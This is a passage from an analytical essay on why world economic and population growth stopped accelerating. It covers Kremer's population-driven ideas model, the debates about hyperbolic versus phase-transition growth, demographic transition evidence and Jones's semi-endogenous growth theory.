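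If every order were equally likely, the four regions that still had inhabitants would fall in order of land area 1 time in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

The ranking of five regions is therefore evidence against the idea that technology developed at random, but it doesn't establish that population was the reason, because anything else that increases with land area would give the same odds. For example, a large landmass has more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, and more climates in which farming might begin. The technology ranking is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Davidson counts the result as evidence for the ideas loop but lists other explanations of the ranking as a question for further research.

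Comparing Tasmania with mainland Australia removes some of these doubts. The two had been connected, so their people began with much the same tools. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a relatively favourable climate, so Tasmania should have done better if land quality had determined the outcome. But this is only one comparison, and the evidence from population density is inconclusive because Tasmania's estimated range includes Australia's figure.

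Tasmanians also lost technology, including the ability to make bone tools. In Kremer's basic model, knowledge can only accumulate, so it can explain slow progress but not decline. Kremer suggests small societies may forget technology faster than they invent it, though he doubts this matters much for the world as a whole.

Britain and mainland Europe offer another comparison, with smaller differences in geography. The sea separated Britain from the mainland around 5500 BCE, and Britain fell behind. Migrants brought farming from the mainland around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. This fits the theory that isolation from a larger population slows progress, but Britain's isolation was never complete.

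Kremer also tried to predict the population densities themselves. He chose the productivity of research so that the model would match the Old World in 1500. The model gave about 0.03 people per square kilometre for both Australia and Tasmania, close to the estimates. For the Americas it gave 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated 0.36. The research productivity he chose also implies that the Old World's population was growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, but world population was growing by only about 0.25%.

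Changing the assumptions narrows the gap. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. The prediction only weakly supports the exact equations because it changes so much with the starting assumptions. The ranking is better evidence because it requires only that larger isolated populations advance faster.

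### Institutions and contact

Countries with more people don't grow faster today. This is consistent with the theory because, where ideas can spread, the population that matters is everyone whose inventions a country can learn about. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium had fewer people but was richer because its education and institutions allowed it to use inventions from all over the world.

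China and India are harder to explain because together they had more than half of the world's people in 1750, yet the industrial revolution began in Britain. Kremer accepts that poverty and poor institutions can make people less inventive, and that over short periods differences in wealth and institutions may matter more than population size.

Kremer argues that a larger population would reduce total invention only under extreme assumptions. Suppose a country's population doubles while its technology stays the same. If land's share is one-third, income per person falls by about 21%. The country would produce fewer inventions overall only if that fall in income cut each person's chance of inventing something by more than half, which requires inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. He adds that over the long run, population grew because technology had improved, so population growth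 did not make people poorer in this way.

He replies that good and bad institutions average out over thousands of years. This works only if institutions did not improve steadily as populations grew. If they did, some of the acceleration he attributes to population came from better laws and property rights. Jones's 2001 model represents such improvements as a larger share of income for inventors. According to Davidson, sudden increases in that share help the model reproduce the rapid rise in living standards around the industrial revolution. Population growth may therefore explain much of the long acceleration, but not why it became so rapid when it did.

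Closer contact between societies could also have sped up growth. A new trade route increases the number of people who can learn from each other, even if the population doesn't grow. Kremer used world population because fire, iron tools and the domestic dog had thousands of years to spread. But he assumed that ideas spread instantly within each region, even though very little technology crossed the Sahara.

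Contact with the Americas after 1492 probably did little to speed up growth just by adding people. On Kremer's figures, it increased the population in touch with the Old World by only about 3%, although other estimates of the American population are higher. Better connections within the Old World could have mattered much more. If so, more people still produced more ideas, but population growth explains less of the acceleration than Kremer's estimates suggest.

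## Whether there was a hyperbolic trend to depart from

The growth rate may have jumped a few times, when people took up farming and again when they took up industry, and stayed roughly level in between. Kremer and Roodman both instead treat history as one long acceleration. If growth did come in jumps, a level rate since 1960 would be normal, and explaining it would not require a break in the ideas loop.

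### Garfinkel's test

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) compares the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of about 1) with the alternative that it rose once, over the centuries around the industrial revolution. It checks both against Kremer's population estimates, a population series for China, and archaeological studies that use radiocarbon dates to estimate a region's population over time.

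To exclude the industrial revolution, Garfinkel dropped the world figures after 1700 and estimated B from the rest. He got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. On the usual estimates, world population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so a B of 0.5 would mean that growth became about 12 times faster over that period, and a B of 0 that it did not speed up at all. The pre-1700 figures therefore conflict with Kremer's estimate of 1.22, but they can't show whether growth accelerated.

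The radiocarbon studies show bursts of population growth in different regions at different times, which archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming. If such bursts were common, population may have grown as fast before 1 CE as it did in the 1,500 years after. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that this evidence is useless here. Paul Christiano, who commented on the essay, trusts it even less, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind.

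Garfinkel concluded that a single modern rise in growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend, and that nobody really knows how fast the world grew before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Most of the population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. Kremer and Roodman both used it. Maddison relied on it heavily for the years before 1500, so it also underlies the usual estimates of world output.

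Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how the two men arrived at their numbers. They often started from the earliest census and worked backwards, apparently choosing round figures for growth. Their estimates for Austria rise by exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They gave places that seemed similar the same growth rate, and 35% of countries have the same growth figure for the period between 1 and 1000 CE. Before 1500, they tended to guess how many people a country's economy could have supported. They give populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, although they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

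McEvedy and Jones also put the world population in 1 CE 100 million below their figure for 1000 because this fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". If they had made the two totals equal, their data would show no growth over those thousand years. A smooth curve fitted to these figures therefore partly reproduces their assumption.

This makes Kremer's results look weaker. His defence of the ancient figures covered only random errors, and errors from fitting a curve are not random. The other historians' estimates he tried were not independent checks. McEvedy and Jones kept their world totals close to earlier ones, and Roodman describes a consensus that grew as authors copied and adjusted each other's figures.

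Estimates of ancient output add little to estimates of population, because they are mostly population multiplied by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier. He used Maddison's estimates for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, and assumed that income per person rose and fell with population in between. His series therefore has income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although Europeans who survived the Black Death probably became richer. To allow for poor data, he gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He based those weights on error ranges of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

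### Whether B is above zero

Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that the important question is whether B is above 0, whereas most of the essay tests whether B is 1. Evidence against a B of 1 does not count against his own estimate of 0.55, which also makes growth hyperbolic. Garfinkel agreed, and had focused on 1 partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to show anything but a large difference, such as that between 0 and 1.

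Roodman also complained that "roughly proportional" is too vague to test, because any curve can fit any history unless someone specifies how large and how persistent the random departures may be. Garfinkel accepted this too. His standard was that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5.

This exchange provides no evidence for a long acceleration but doesn't rule one out. Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes 0, and its upper limit is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The exact limits deserve little weight because Garfinkel treated random shocks more simply than Roodman did.

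Christiano showed how much depends on the estimate of world output in 1 CE. If output grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate would give 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before 1 CE. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE would then have become about $21 trillion by 1 CE, more than a quarter of world output in 2019. That is absurd, so growth must have sped up. But if the true figure for 1 CE was higher, and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth before 1 CE, which is much more plausible.

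Christiano therefore agreed to set aside the growth estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, but he did not think this favoured Garfinkel, because it removed evidence on both sides. Estimated growth in those centuries was faster than before, which supports gradual acceleration, but slower than Roodman's model predicted, which counts against it.

### The case for a single transition

Because the early figures are so inconclusive, other knowledge of economic history matters more. Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began, and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries. He reports that most prominent economic historians hold a version of this view. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was cheap, so it became profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. Invention eventually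 became self-sustaining.

Garfinkel adds that farming economies grew in different ways from industrial ones. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE came from new crops, drained marshes, terraced hills and wider markets, and much less came from better machines. Almost all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited output until coal came into wide use. Britain industrialised first, although China was about as advanced and had some 30 times as many people.

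Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, because something must have made them all appear together. If energy, transport, education and law had each improved at their own pace, growth would have risen gradually. Growth was also rising before coal became important in the 19th century. Garfinkel attributes much of the growth between 1500 and 1800 to trade and to American crops such as potatoes and maize. He calls their arrival something of a fluke, though he grants that one could also credit it to technological progress.

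Britain's early start is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance plays a large role in Roodman's model. Garfinkel recalls that growth takes off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. The model does not require an industrial revolution in any particular century, and it does not represent individual countries.

Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, explained why gradual and sudden growth can be hard to tell apart. When tractors replace ploughs, the first farms to buy them gain the most, later ones gain less, and the gains end once every farm has one. The economy appears to grow smoothly when many such improvements arrive close together, and to stagnate when they are far apart.

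### Hanson's growth phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned the idea of separate phases into a formula. He took a series for world output that begins in 2 million BCE and fitted it with a sum of exponentials:

Y = a₁·2^(t/T₁) + a₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has a starting size a and a doubling time T. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the others. The best fit had four terms.

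| Phase | Doubling time | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson suspected that the 58-year phase appeared only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit. He tried combining each pair of phases, x and y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the simple sum when a is 1. A higher a makes the change more abrupt, and an a closer to 0 makes it more gradual. He estimated a to be 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, where the two competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He preferred this version, which needs only three phases. Its industrial phase has a doubling time of 6.3 years but does not overtake farming until about 2020.

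The four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. The oldest data are also doubtful. Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 paper that probably contains a mistake. When Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for land area and population density, he got 9.65 million.

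A better test is prediction. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

The two kinds of model also imply different futures. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises a little with every doubling of output. In Hanson's sum, it stays level for as long as one phase dominates, however large the economy becomes, and then jumps. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, output in his preferred version would double every one to three weeks, probably starting within a century. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers this a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for the phases to follow a pattern.

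Hanson's phases account for only part of the recent slowdown. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, which is close to the actual rate between 1950 and 1973 but about one percentage point above the rate between 2000 and 2019. On Roodman's hyperbola, the gap was nearly three points by 2019. In Hanson's preferred version, growth rises slowly towards 11.6% a year, but there is no sign of such a rise.

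Roodman objects that growth in Hanson's formula depends on the date rather than on the state of the world. Taken literally, the formula implies that industry was already growing at its modern rate 2 million years ago but was too small to see. Hanson offers a more believable interpretation, in which a new phase requires an economy of a certain size, or larger economies have more chances to discover one. This would preserve part of the ideas loop, because a larger population would bring the next jump in growth sooner, even though it would not raise growth year by year.

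### When productivity began to rise in England

England has unusually good wage records since the Middle Ages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used them in *When Did Growth Begin?* to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. When more people work the same land, wages fall unless productivity rises. The Black Death and later plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Bouscasse and colleagues used the change in wages around the Black Death to estimate how strongly wages respond to population. They then attributed to productivity the wage changes that population and capital could not explain.

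English wages and population were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

This looks like a sudden start, but the English records rule out only rapid progress in the Middle Ages, not very slow progress that was gradually speeding up. The range for productivity growth before 1600 runs from −1% to 1% a decade. In the simple model of the ideas loop, productivity grows ρ times as fast as population, where ρ is land's share of output. World population growth of 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, would therefore require productivity growth of only 0.3% to 0.5% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that growth as slow as Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500 is within their range.

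Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of land's share, ρ, support Garfinkel more clearly. The share was about 0.54 before 1760, well above the one-third that Kremer considered a generous estimate. By 1860 it had fallen to 0.29, because steam engines burned coal, whereas horses and hearths had needed land for fodder and firewood. When Bouscasse and colleagues held the share constant, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 was 16% per decade instead of 5%. Much of what looks like faster invention therefore came from the economy's reduced dependence on land.

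That escape could have started the acceleration. In the ideas loop, growth speeds up only if λ/ρ is greater than β. If λ is 1, λ/ρ rose from about 1.9 before 1760 to 3.4 in 1860. With β at about 3, as in some modern estimates, the loop would have been too weak to accelerate growth before 1760 but strong enough by 1860. With Kremer's β of 0.6, it would have been strong enough all along. The theory can therefore produce a long trend or a single transition, depending on how quickly ideas became harder to find in the distant past, which nobody has measured.

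England was also a small country that may have been catching up with its neighbours. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and international trade among the possible causes of its growth, and both would have given England access to more people's ideas. Other estimates disagree about the timing. Broadberry and colleagues found slow, steady growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards, while Gregory Clark estimates that productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

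Recent work on productivity proposes a different kind of step. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, percentage growth declines. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts follow it too. If they are right, slowing productivity growth is normal between steps. But Philippon's dates differ from Hanson's 1730 and 1903 and from the English start in 1600, which suggests that the steps depend partly on the data and the formula.

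### What the figures after 1500 show

World output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times since, according to Roodman's and Maddison's figures. More than half of the growth that the hyperbola describes therefore took place after 1500. The data for 1500 to 1800 are still rough, but much better than anything earlier.

The ancient figures are good enough to show that growth after 1500 was clearly faster than the average before it. Output grew by an average of about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and by about 0.35% a year between 1500 and 1820. Doubling or halving the figure for 10,000 BCE hardly changes the earlier average, because that average covers 11,500 years. But the growth rate may have risen slowly for thousands of years before 1500, or stayed flat until shortly before then.

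The later acceleration is much better established. Between 1950 and 1973, the world economy was about 22 times its average size between 1500 and 1820, and it grew about 14 times as fast, at 4.9% a year. These ratios correspond to a B of roughly 0.85, which is higher than Roodman's estimate for the whole series. After 1973, the growth rate fell even though output kept doubling.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show that growth since the 1960s departed from a 12,000-year trend, but it does show that more than four centuries of acceleration ended. If the ideas loop caused that acceleration, something must have weakened the loop, whereas if a single transition to industry caused it, growth would have stopped rising anyway once enough countries had industrialized. Such a transition would fit the order of events, since growth levelled off at the frontier before it did in the world as a whole.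 But it does not by itself explain why population growth has fallen since 1963, which needs explaining whatever happened before 1500.

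## How falling birth rates cut the link from output to people

World population growth has slowed since 1963 because parents almost everywhere have had fewer children. This fall in births is the later half of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows faster. Birth rates fall decades later, and growth slows. The transition began in northern Europe in the late 18th century. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2024) found it complete or in progress in nearly all of the 186 countries studied.

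### Deaths first, then births

Sweden has compiled national population statistics since 1749, longer than any other country. Vogl (2026) uses them in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* to follow the country's demographic transition from beginning to end. Life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1800 to 45 in 1850 and 52 in 1900. The share of babies who died before their first birthday fell from more than a quarter in 1800 to about one in nine in 1900. Women had about 4.5 children each until around 1880, when a lasting decline began. The average fell to about 4 in 1900, a little over 2 in 1950 and about 1.5 in 2000.

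A population's long-run growth depends on how many daughters each woman has who live to become mothers. Longer lives raise that number even if women have no more children. By Vogl's formula, Swedish women would have needed to have about 35% fewer children to keep population growth at its old rate, given the rise in life expectancy between 1800 and 1900. By 1900 they were having only about 12% fewer. Births did not fall far enough to offset longer lives until about 1917.

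Delventhal and his colleagues dated the same two declines in other countries. They fitted a line to each country's birth and death rates that was flat at first, sloped down and then became flat again.

| Country | Death rate begins to fall | Birth rate begins to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1794 | 1885 |
| Denmark | 1834 | 1886 |
| Spain | 1890 | 1890 |
| Chile | 1921 | 1929 |
| Malaysia | about 1908 | 1958 |

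Not every country followed the usual order. In France, births began to fall many decades before deaths did.

Birth rates began to fall much later in most of the world than in Britain. Delventhal and colleagues could date the start of the decline for 123 countries. It began before 1900 in only 17 of them, and between 1960 and 1990 in 71.

The later transitions also produced faster population growth. Poorer countries could adopt vaccines, clean water and antibiotics that richer ones had taken a century to develop. The death rate dropped by about 0.2 per 1,000 people a year where it began to fall before 1870, and by about 1 per 1,000 a year where it began to fall between 1930 and 1960. Most non-European populations also started with six or more children per woman, while late marriage had long kept the European figure lower. After 1950, natural growth (births minus deaths) exceeded 2.5% a year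 at some point in all six non-Western regions that Vogl examines.

Birth rates could therefore start falling in rich countries around 1880 while world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. Suppose that 30% of people live in rich countries, where the population grows by 1.2% a year, and the other 70% live in poorer countries, where it grows by 2.5%. World population then grows by 2.1% a year, close to the actual peak, even if growth in the rich countries has been slowing for decades.

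Birth rates have since fallen in poorer countries too. The United Nations estimates that the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024. The average is now about 1.3 in East and South-East Asia and 4.3 in sub-Saharan Africa, where it has fallen by a third since 1980.

### Why richer parents had fewer children

In the ideas loop, parents who can feed more children have more of them. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1960 that rising incomes eventually have the opposite effect. Raising a child takes time, and parents with higher wages lose more earnings for each hour they spend at home. Becker and Gregg Lewis later added that as parents grow richer, they increase their spending on each child's education more than the number of children they have.

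Galor (2011), in *The Demographic Transition*, shows why higher income alone might change nothing. Suppose that parents always devote the same share of their time to their children. The number they have is then

n = γ / (a + b·e)

where γ is that share, a is the time that a child takes without any schooling, e is the amount of schooling and b is the time that each unit of schooling takes. Wages do not appear in the equation. A higher wage lets parents afford more children, but it makes each child more expensive by the same percentage. Schooling, by contrast, does reduce the number. If parents devote 30% of their time to children and each child takes 5%, they have six. If schooling takes another 5% per child, they have three.

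Income also poorly predicts when births began to fall. In 1870, income per person was $3,190 in England, $1,840 in Germany, and about a third of the English level in Finland. Yet, according to Galor, births started to fall in all three countries within the same decade. He also cites studies of France and of a large group of countries in which higher income was associated with more children, after controlling for schooling and child deaths.

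Delventhal and colleagues give income a larger role. Average income was about $2,700 per person when countries' birth rates began to fall. They consider this level roughly stable over time, although the average for different periods ranges from about $1,500 to $4,400. When they predicted from income alone when the declines would start, most of the predictions were too early, and they missed the cluster of countries that started around 1900 and the larger one in the 1960s. The predictions improved a great deal when the calculation included how many other countries had already started. Nearby countries with similar languages had an especially strong effect.

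Oded Galor and David Weil offered a different explanation in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. When technology changes quickly, skills go out of date, and educated people adapt more easily. Parents therefore gain more from educating their children, and they have fewer children. In this model, faster technological progress at first raises incomes enough for families to grow. As progress speeds up further, schooling becomes more valuable and families shrink.

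One of the best tests of this idea comes from the American South, where a health campaign around 1910 got rid of hookworm, a parasite that left children too tired to learn. The disease killed very few people and adults rarely had it, so its disappearance mainly made schooling more worthwhile. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that births fell as a result. Galor also cites evidence that education reduced fertility in 19th-century Prussia, and that each extra sibling made English children less likely to learn to read.

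Other evidence is less favourable. In Norway and Israel, families that had an extra child because of a twin birth gave their other children about as much education as they otherwise would have. Galor, who helped create the theory, replies that parents in rich countries can make up for an unplanned child in other ways, such as by leaving smaller inheritances.

Lower child mortality reduces the number of births but not the number of children who grow up, which determines population growth. Parents who want three surviving children need fewer births when fewer children die. After Sweden introduced smallpox vaccination, women had fewer babies, but about as many of their children survived as before. Vogl reports a rough consensus that lower child mortality has this effect in general. It could reduce the number of survivors only if parents had been having many extra children in case some died,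 and researchers have found little evidence of that.

Galor adds that English death rates had been falling for 140 years before births fell sharply. This argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because *The Demographic Transition in the First World* reports that deaths in much of north-western and central Europe stopped falling in the 1820s and 1830s and resumed falling only around the 1870s, just when births began to decline.

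There is better evidence that rising women's wages reduce birth rates. If mothers do most of the childcare, a 10% rise in women's wages makes a child 10% more expensive but raises the household's income by less than 10%, because the father earns the same as before. In Sweden, women did much of the dairy work, so a rise in the world price of butter raised their wages. The economist Paul Schultz found that fertility fell when this happened.

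Modern contraception came too late to explain the decline in birth rates in Europe and North America. In poorer countries, it has helped couples have the number of children they want, but most of the decline came from couples wanting fewer. A randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women had about five children each, found that free contraceptives had no effect on births. Trials in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi found moderate reductions from broader family planning programmes, which also gave advice and tried to persuade couples that smaller families were better.

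Persuasion and example seem to have affected when fertility fell elsewhere too. In Brazil, it fell sooner in places that had begun to receive television programmes featuring small families. Vogl describes an emerging consensus that economic change reduced the number of children that suited parents, while culture influenced when and where they started having fewer. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi also conclude that no single factor explains every fertility transition.

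The recent decline is harder to explain. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, find that it is strongest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They argue that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

### Why output stopped producing more people

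Davidson's explanation for the end of the acceleration holds whichever of these causes mattered most. It requires only that population stopped being an accumulable input, meaning that extra output no longer leads to extra people. In developed countries, fertility has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen, and the extra output has made people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number.

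Growth accelerates only if λ/ρ (research crowding divided by the fixed share) is greater than β, the difficulty of ideas. The fixed share is the combined share of all inputs that don't grow when output grows. In Kremer's example, with λ = 1 and only land fixed, at a share of 0.1, λ/ρ was 10. Once higher output no longer leads to more people, labour's share of 0.6 also counts as fixed, which raises ρ to 0.7 and lowers λ/ρ to about 1.4.

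If β is about 3, as in some modern estimates, 10 is more than enough for acceleration and 1.4 is much too little. But if β is 0.6, as Kremer estimated, growth would have kept accelerating even after births fell. The fall in births is therefore enough to explain why acceleration stopped only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, with β above about 1.4.

This calculation assumes that research effort still rises with output, because money can buy laboratories and equipment. If research depends only on the number of researchers, extra output adds nothing to research unless a larger share of people become researchers, and that share cannot rise above 100%.

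In some models, the acceleration of growth itself causes births to fall. Births fall in Galor and Weil's model when technology improves fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, and in Charles Jones's 2001 model when people become rich enough. A hyperbola fitted to earlier history would miss this change, because it assumes that population responds to output in the same way at every level of income.

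### Whether the dates fit

According to Davidson, growth should have stopped accelerating shortly after 1880. Frontier income has grown steadily since about 1900, which seems to fit this prediction, and catch-up growth explains much of the later rise in world output growth.

The timing supports Davidson's account less strongly than it appears to, because children take a long time to become inventors. A child born in 1885, when British births began to fall, was only 15 in 1900, so fewer births could hardly have reduced the number of adult researchers before about 1910. This delay does not rule out the account, because income growth varies so much from one decade to the next that nobody can say whether it levelled off in 1900 or 1920.

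The United States fits this explanation less well. Delventhal and colleagues count it among the earliest countries to start the demographic transition, and its population growth slowed during the 19th century, while growth in income per person rose a little. If the country's own population had been driving its income growth, that growth should have stopped rising sooner. One possible explanation is that Americans were also using ideas from Europe, where population growth had not yet slowed.

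That answer raises a larger objection. If ideas cross borders, world population should matter, and world population growth kept rising for about 60 years after frontier growth levelled off. More and more people should have been producing ideas for the United States to use.

The best reply is that most of the additional people had little chance to contribute to advanced technology. Population grew fastest in poor countries with few schools and laboratories. Growth there came largely from medicine developed elsewhere, which reduced deaths, and much less from rising incomes. Most of the people in a position to develop new technology lived in Europe and North America, where births were already falling.

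This reply is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence that the ideas loop operated in earlier times. Kremer related the growth of world population to its total size, which included hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian farmers. If most people in 1930 contributed little to the world's stock of ideas, the same may have been true in 1730, which would make world population a poor measure of how many people were looking for ideas. Farmers may have been able to make simple farming improvements on their own, whereas electrical engineering needed universities, but that would mean the link between population and ideas had changed by 1900.

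A shortage of young researchers caused by falling births also cannot explain the drop in world output growth after 1973. People born in 1963, when population growth peaked, were only ten years old in 1973, so there was not yet any such shortage.

Davidson's account explains why population growth fell and helps explain why frontier growth did not keep accelerating in the 20th century. It does not explain why frontier growth levelled off as early as 1900, or why it then stayed steady for so long while population growth slowed.

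### The biological limit on population growth

Even if parents had continued to have large families, population could not have followed the hyperbola for much longer. Vogl gives an approximate formula for a population's long-run growth rate:

growth rate ≈ ln(f × ℓ × TFR) / T

TFR is the number of children per woman, f is the share of babies who are girls (about 0.49), and ℓ is the chance that a girl survives to the average age of motherhood. The product of these three is the number of surviving daughters per woman. T is the length of a generation, about 29 years.

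High death rates used to keep this limit very low. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports that women in early farming societies had four to six children on average, and that at least half of the children died before they were old enough to have their own. With five children and half of them surviving, the formula gives growth of about 0.7% a year. With six, it gives about 1.3%. The growth rate implied by the hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960 passed 0.7% in the 1880s and 1.3% around 1950. If death rates had not fallen, population would have dropped below the curve between those dates.

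Lower death rates raised the limit on how fast a population could grow but did not remove it. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, used modern medicine but strictly rejected birth control. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* reports that married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each. Time gave the community's birth rate as 45.9 per 1,000 people a year, so births could have increased its population by at most about 4.6% a year, even if nobody had died. The Amish, another religious group with large families, have doubled in number about every 20 years over the past century, or grown by about 3.6% a year, according to figures in MercatorNet's *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world*.

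*Social Enhancement of World Population Growth* (Fowler 1982) used a much higher limit on births. Fowler, a physicist, had independently rediscovered the hyperbola and found that it reached infinity in 2025. He calculated that staying on the curve would require every woman of childbearing age to have a baby every year by 2015, which he took to be the absolute limit. That amounts to about 30 children each. At that birth rate, Vogl's formula gives population growth of about 9% a year, which the 1960 hyperbola reaches in 2016, a year after Fowler's date.

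| Limit on population growth | Growth per year | Year the 1960 hyperbola exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Amish growth over the past century | 3.6% | 1999 |
| Hutterite birth rate with no deaths | 4.6% | 2005 |
| Ten children per woman, all surviving | 5.5% | 2009 |
| A baby every year | 9.3% | 2016 |

World population was unlikely ever to grow faster than its most fertile communities, so it would probably have fallen below the hyperbola between about 1999 and 2009. Its growth peaked in 1963 at a little over 2% a year, about half the rate that the Hutterite birth rate would allow. The biological limit therefore did not cause the break in the 1960s, and growth in the rich countries of 1900 was even further below that limit.

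Fowler expected the limit to make little difference before 2000. He forecast a population of 7.7 to 8.0 billion for that year, but the actual figure was about 6.2 billion because couples had chosen to have fewer children. He had seen no sign of a change in the previous ten years of data, although the population growth rate had peaked almost two decades before he wrote.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the biological limit on population growth from the effect of smaller families. If population had followed the 1960 hyperbola until growth reached 4% a year, in 2002, and had then kept growing at 4%, there would now be about 19 billion people. The hyperbola itself gives 480 billion, and the actual population is 8.3 billion. The biological limit alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between the hyperbola and reality, and smaller families explain the remaining difference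 between 19 billion and 8.3 billion.

The fall in births also made population growth stop accelerating about 40 years sooner than it otherwise would have. If births had not fallen, the number of possible inventors would have kept rising by about 4% a year. If ideas get harder to find, technology would then have settled into fast but steady growth. Population growth alone could not have kept speeding up the ideas loop much beyond the start of the 21st century, however many children people wanted.

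## Why income per person kept growing at a steady rate

Income per person at the frontier grew by about 2% a year for more than a century, which falling birth rates do not explain. Charles Jones published the best-known explanation in 1995. In his model, ideas get harder to find, but growth in the number of researchers offsets this, so technology improves at a steady rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people inside the economy produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given.

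### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

Jones's theory uses the same equation for new ideas as the ideas loop, with R, the number of researchers, in place of the whole population. Dividing both sides by A, the level of technology, gives

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, and better technology lowers it because the next improvement is harder to find. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

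**g = λn/β**

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, which is in line with modern estimates. Technology then grows by about 0.33% a year. This is because each 1% improvement makes the next one 3% harder, and the research workforce takes three years to grow by 3%.

Growth tends to return to this rate. If technology improved by 1% a year, research would get 3% harder each year while the number of researchers rose by only 1%, so progress would slow. If technology improved by only 0.1% a year, the number of researchers would grow faster than the difficulty of research, and progress would speed up.

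A one-off increase in the share of people doing research therefore makes the economy permanently richer but raises its growth rate only temporarily. How long the faster growth lasts depends on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows by 2% a year when its long-run rate is 1%. Half of that gap closes in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years to close if β is 0.2.

The formula applies jointly to all the countries that share ideas. It explains why growth can be steady, but a growth rate of 0.33% is far too low. In Jones's version, income per person eventually grows as fast as technology, so at that rate it would take about 210 years to double, six times as long as it has actually taken.

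Kremer's exponents, λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, would give 2% growth, but only because he assumed that technology was already growing at its long-run rate. If something had temporarily pushed growth above that rate, his method would overstate how easy ideas are to find.

### Where the rest of the 2% came from

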